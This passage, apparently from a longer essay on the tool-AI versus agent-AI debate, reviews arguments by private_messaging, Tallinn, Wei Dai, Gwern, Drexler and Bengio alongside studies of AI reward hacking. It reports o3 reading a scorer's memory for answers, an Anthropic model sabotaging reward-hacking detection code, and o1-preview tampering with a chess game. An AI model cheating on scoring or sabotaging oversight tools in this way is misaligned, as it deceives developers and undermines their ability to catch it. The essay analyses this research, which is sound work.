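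But understanding a request doesn't determine what training has rewarded. private_messaging discussed this in another exchange, about a robot that writes numbers on a blackboard while an operator presses a reward button whenever it writes a prime. On private_messaging's account, the robot learns a function that checks the blackboard for primes, and it chooses actions that score well on that function. The button isn't part of the function, so the robot has no reason to press it. This differs from the prediction that strong maximizers will wirehead, and it even describes how training could produce a goal about something outside the machine. The other user objected that the robot keeps learning, so if its arm ever bumps into the button, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. private_messaging agreed, and disputed only that the robot would foresee this.

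Developers now see the equivalent of the arm hitting the button in reward hacking, where a system gets a high score by a route its designers did not intend. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Its researchers gave OpenAI's model o3 programming and research tasks that software scores automatically. They found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on one set of tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on a set where the model could see the scoring code. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and submitted that. When the researchers asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behavior was what the user wanted, its answer was no every time.

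Researchers at Anthropic studied the broader effects of such training on a model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that reports success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in tests unrelated to passing programming exercises. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs.

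Both studies support private_messaging's claim about what gets optimized. The developers wanted working programs, but training raised a number computed by software, and when the models could raise that number without producing a working program, they often did, as in plan B in the factory. The parallel isn't exact, because a language model is produced by optimization and may not itself search for the maximum of anything. The Anthropic team also started its model off with descriptions of the tricks, so the 12 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary models.

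The studies are much harder to reconcile with the idea that such a program is harmless. private_messaging's solver looks for a maximum inside a simulation that leaves out the engineers, whereas these models worked on the same computers as the software that scored them. The Anthropic model's sabotage targeted a tool that people would have used to catch it. The researchers found a remedy that fits private_messaging's emphasis on what designers specify. When they told the model during training that the tricks were acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as often, but most of the sabotage and deception disappeared.

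## Will people build optimizers that act on the world?

If nobody had a reason to build a machine that acts on a goal about the world, it would matter little that such goals are hard to write. private_messaging expected solvers and models to meet people's needs first. Other LessWrong users expected somebody to connect a solver to sensors and motors, give it something to maximize and leave it running.

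### Closing the loop

The cannon shows what such a connection changes. Its solver chose an elevation of 25.9 degrees for a target 800 meters away, using a formula with no air in it. Suppose the ball lands at 640 meters. Engineers now add a sensor that reports the landing point and an updater that corrects the formula. The ball covered 0.8 of the predicted distance, so the updater multiplies the model's range by 0.8:

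g(θ) = 0.8 × 100² × sin(2θ) / 9.81

The predicted gap is zero when sin(2θ) is about 0.981, so the solver re-aims at about 39.4 degrees. Air doesn't shorten every shot by the same fraction, so the second ball might land at 790 meters. The updater corrects the formula again, and the solver raises the barrel to about 41.7 degrees.

This is a closed loop, in which a system acts, senses the result, updates its model and acts again. The solver still minimizes a function computed on a model, as private_messaging said. But the whole system steers a real ball toward a real target, and it will correct for a headwind that nobody programmed into it. One LessWrong user later suggested saying that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviorist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By that test, the cannon "wants" to hit the target, to a very small degree.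 Nothing in the system would lead it to stop someone from unplugging it, though, because its model doesn't include people or the plug.

Jaan Tallinn had raised the general version with Karnofsky in 2011. He asked whether someone with a tool that predicts well what any action would lead to could trivially add a main loop that uses it to maximize an explicit utility function. The loop would run the predictor on each available action, score the results, carry out the best action and start again. Karnofsky answered that this was probably true, but that a loop that could only send packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. He thought a clever enough program would probably find a way around this limit.

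Tallinn also thought the owner would ask the tool how to improve its source code, since that would be the easiest gain. Karnofsky expected an owner to want weapons and medicines first, and thought a tool could supply both without knowing how to make itself more intelligent in general. That isn't very reassuring, because a tool that designs overwhelming weapons for its owner is dangerous even without a loop.

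Karnofsky had said only that tools were possible and safer, not that nobody could build an agent. If Tallinn was right, though, the safety of a powerful tool depends on every owner declining to add the short piece of code that would turn it into an agent. Human approval may not add much safety either. A LessWrong user joked about a tool that receives the request "peace on earth" and prompts its owner to press Enter, with the result that two years later only crickets and sunshine are left.

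### Wei Dai's questions

In 2013 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, asked private_messaging in the comments on *Using computers to find a cure* whether AI would ever achieve complicated goals in the real world, such as producing a cancer cure and delivering it to everyone who needs it. Dai also asked how such an AI could work without a utility function over a complex domain.

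private_messaging began with a practical limit, which is that specifying a goal can't take much more work than achieving it some other way. Nobody would write a cancer-curing function over a model so complicated that they couldn't look inside it. They would work in stages. An optimization algorithm can improve itself without a model of the world, and does so more effectively than with one. It can then build a world model without maximizing anything about the world. Only after that would people write a utility function, and they would run the optimizer on the model alone and inspect the results as they went. Dry runs of this kind are easy, whereas making a program's output change the world takes a good deal of extra work.

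Dai asked whether everyone with such an algorithm would be so careful, since a lathe can hurt only its operator, but the algorithm could take over the world, through economic competition if not by killing everyone. private_messaging replied with a version of a Russian proverb, that you can't impress a surgeon with the dangers of removing tonsils from the wrong end of the patient, meaning that avoiding the mistake doesn't take much care. private_messaging added that people can invent a story in which any technology dooms or saves us, so the existence of such a story isn't evidence either way.

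private_messaging then asked Dai to imagine a nearly magical optimizer. It takes a description of a domain and a scoring function, and returns the input with the highest score. What would Dai do with it, and what could go wrong? Dai proposed searching for a neural network that matches a person's recorded behavior, perhaps from chat logs, and using this model of a mind to help build a Friendly AI. private_messaging thought the search would probably return a network that had simply memorized the logs. Dai would get useless answers, and the world would be fine.

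Dai said that nobody had called every mistake fatal, and that the danger was in the second step, where a convincing but false philosophical insight might lead someone to build an AI with the wrong utility function. private_messaging answered that the builder would be relying on the same faulty source for technical advice, and that nonsensical technical advice would not produce a working AI.

Finally, Dai asked whether private_messaging was assuming that nobody would be tempted to build an AI that continuously makes models and optimizes over them in a closed loop, that such an AI would be infeasible, or that it would lose to systems with handcrafted models that people can inspect. private_messaging replied that models don't have to be handcrafted for people to inspect them, since anyone can put a virtual camera in a physics simulation. The commenter also argued that self-willed systems would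 come "awfully late without bringing in any novel problem solving capacity whatsoever", because parts that people already used as tools would do the real thinking in them. The commenter compared the situation to a society of highly trained specialists where no one cares about the birth of a mutant baby who will grow up perfectly selfish, with an IQ of exactly 100.

The camera works for a simulation of objects in space, but a learned model may not contain a scene to photograph. The comparison with the baby has a worse problem, because a closed loop gives the program new information. In the cannon example, the miss shrank from 160 meters to 10 with the same solver and no faster computer, because the program used information it could get only by firing. The selfish newcomer could also use the specialists. An agent that can run the best drug-search program is about as good at finding drugs as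 anyone else who runs it, and it can start the next job without waiting for instructions.

### Speed and the person in the middle

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the writer Gwern Branwen, makes the fullest case that agents will displace tools. It gives an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

The economic argument is based on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to produce a plan and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Making the program a thousand times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to just over ten. After that, almost no more time can be saved without removing the person. In high-frequency trading, where fractions of a second decide who profits, a firm can't keep many people in the process.

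The person may also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where a human and an engine play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes a simple misclick. People also usually want a result more than advice. A driver who consults Google Maps wants to get to the destination and would be happy not to drive.

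The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose what to do next. For example, a laboratory might need to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works. A program that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range each time and find the dose in about ten tests. If it has to list all its tests in advance, it needs nearly 1,000. Karnofsky's answer was that a tool can recommend each test and leave a person to run it. This still takes about ten tests, but the program has to wait for a person to run each one, which is slow.

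Gwern also offered a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to report its answer, so it can match any tool, and it will do better whenever acting helps. As he noted, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also leaves out the harm that the agent's mistakes do to other people.

Many of his examples take place inside a computer, such as a neural network that selects which part of an image to examine closely, or a training process that picks its own data. private_messaging could accept all of these, since they need neither motors nor a goal about the world. The economic argument is harder to answer because it gives many people a reason to connect a solver to something and stop checking each step, even though it doesn't prove that anyone will write a utility function over states of the world.

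### Agents in 2025 and 2026

About eleven years after the dispute, participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion still disagreed about who had been right. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". The writer of another comment said they would admit to having been very wrong if, in five more years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people.

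Agents arrived well within the five years. METR measures them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about five hours on software tasks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. From 2019 through 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. An agent on a long software task runs commands, reads the output and changes its plan, as the cannon does in its loop, but it acts on a computer instead of a firing range.

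The exact figures are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Work inside companies also differs from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own AI use. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Agents are also weaker on judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

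This matters a good deal for forecasts, but much less for Dai's question of whether people would be tempted to close the loop. People plainly were tempted. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write that AI development increasingly draws on systems' capacity to act on the world and on other agents, because this gives users abilities that passive systems lack. Developers often closed the loop much as Tallinn had suggested, by wrapping a text-predicting model in a program that prompts it for a plan, carries out the plan, shows it the result and prompts it again.

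Mathematics offers evidence for both sides. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？* (2026), described the work as a complete loop of constructing, correcting and verifying. This counts against the claim that such loops add no problem-solving power. But nobody has published a run of the same model on the same problem without the loop, so we can't say how much it added. The agents were also working on a proof, a goal that could be stated exactly without mentioning the physical world.

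A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). From the outside this looks very like private_messaging's picture, in which someone specifies a problem, the machine returns an answer and people decide what to do with it, though a single prompt doesn't show what the model did before it answered. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This also fits the picture, since private_messaging had expected the cancer program to fail in much the same way.

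### Chess engines and language models

Chess engines are perhaps the best example on private_messaging's side. They have been far stronger than any person for years, and they play whole games without anyone approving the moves. Yet an engine has never distracted its opponent or broken into the tournament's computer to win, because its search covers only legal moves. Engines are safe because of their limited domain, not because a person checks their moves, which supports private_messaging's version of the argument better than Karnofsky's.

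Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested language models in a wider domain by giving them access to a computer's command line and telling them to win against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines (Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and colleagues, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 attempts (37 percent) and won that way in seven. DeepSeek's R1 also tried this unprompted, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that ordinary play wouldn't work.

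Chess skill doesn't explain the difference, since Stockfish was a much better player than the language models. Stockfish could choose only among chess moves, while the language models could choose any command they could type. The researchers had set up a contest that the models were bound to lose if they played fairly, so little can be inferred about ordinary use from the 37 percent figure. But the command-line access wasn't unusual. Companies sell coding agents that can run commands because agents that can't are much less useful. private_messaging was right that designers decide what a program can consider, but seems to have been wrong to expect them to keep that range of options narrow.

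### Current defenders

In 2026 a LessWrong writer used decision theory to revive part of the argument. The writer disputed the inference that a useful AI must be hard to exploit, must therefore maximize some utility function, and will therefore try to take over everything. The last step fails, the writer argued, because a utility function can score actions as well as outcomes. For example, given a trading agent that cares only about profit, a second agent could score 1 for making the trade the first would make when that trade is legal, 1 for making no trade when it isn't, and 0 for anything else. The second agent maximizes a utility function and still obeys the law. Building it might take two training runs instead of one, which is expensive but feasible.

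The writer expected leading AI companies to prefer agents with limits like these, because customers don't want a malfunctioning agent to delete their files. This preference could weaken as systems become superhuman and people give them more authority. The writer admitted that the two-step method requires somebody to build the unrestricted agent first, and that a capable enough one might do harm before anyone trains the copy.

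Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a similar position by thinking about selection. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argued that every ability an animal has evolved to serve survival, because evolution kept the animals that survived. Developers keep the model settings that do well on training tasks, which don't include the system's own survival. The result by default is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. The philosopher Boudry cites Drexler in *What Does AI Want?* and says that a language model will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks it anything.

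That is true of a model on its own, but not of one that a program keeps prompting. Drexler was more careful. In a revised version of his essay, *The Resource Frame* (2026), he accepted that AI systems can and do pursue goals, either because they imitate the people in their training data or because developers trained them by reinforcement learning. He also accepted that the argument about instrumental goals applies to any system that really acts on final goals. For large projects, he proposed dividing the work as organizations do. Some AI systems would draft competing plans, others would help people compare them, and others would carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, while a separate group would monitor the results.

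Drexler thinks his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one way of building capable systems that stay under control. This argument works against anyone who says disaster is inevitable, but Dai and Gwern were asking what people would choose to build. A safe design doesn't help much if its users lose business to competitors who leave out the monitoring.

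In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, proposed deliberately building an AI that works only as a tool, called "Scientist AI". It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities so that it doesn't sound more certain than the evidence allows. Neither part chooses actions to achieve anything in the world. This design is close to what private_messaging thought ordinary AI already was.

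Bengio and his colleagues proposed the Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents they believed companies were racing to build. One of its uses would be as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability is too high. private_messaging had expected tools of this kind to come first and leave little demand for anything else. Bengio thought somebody would have to pay for them, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop them.
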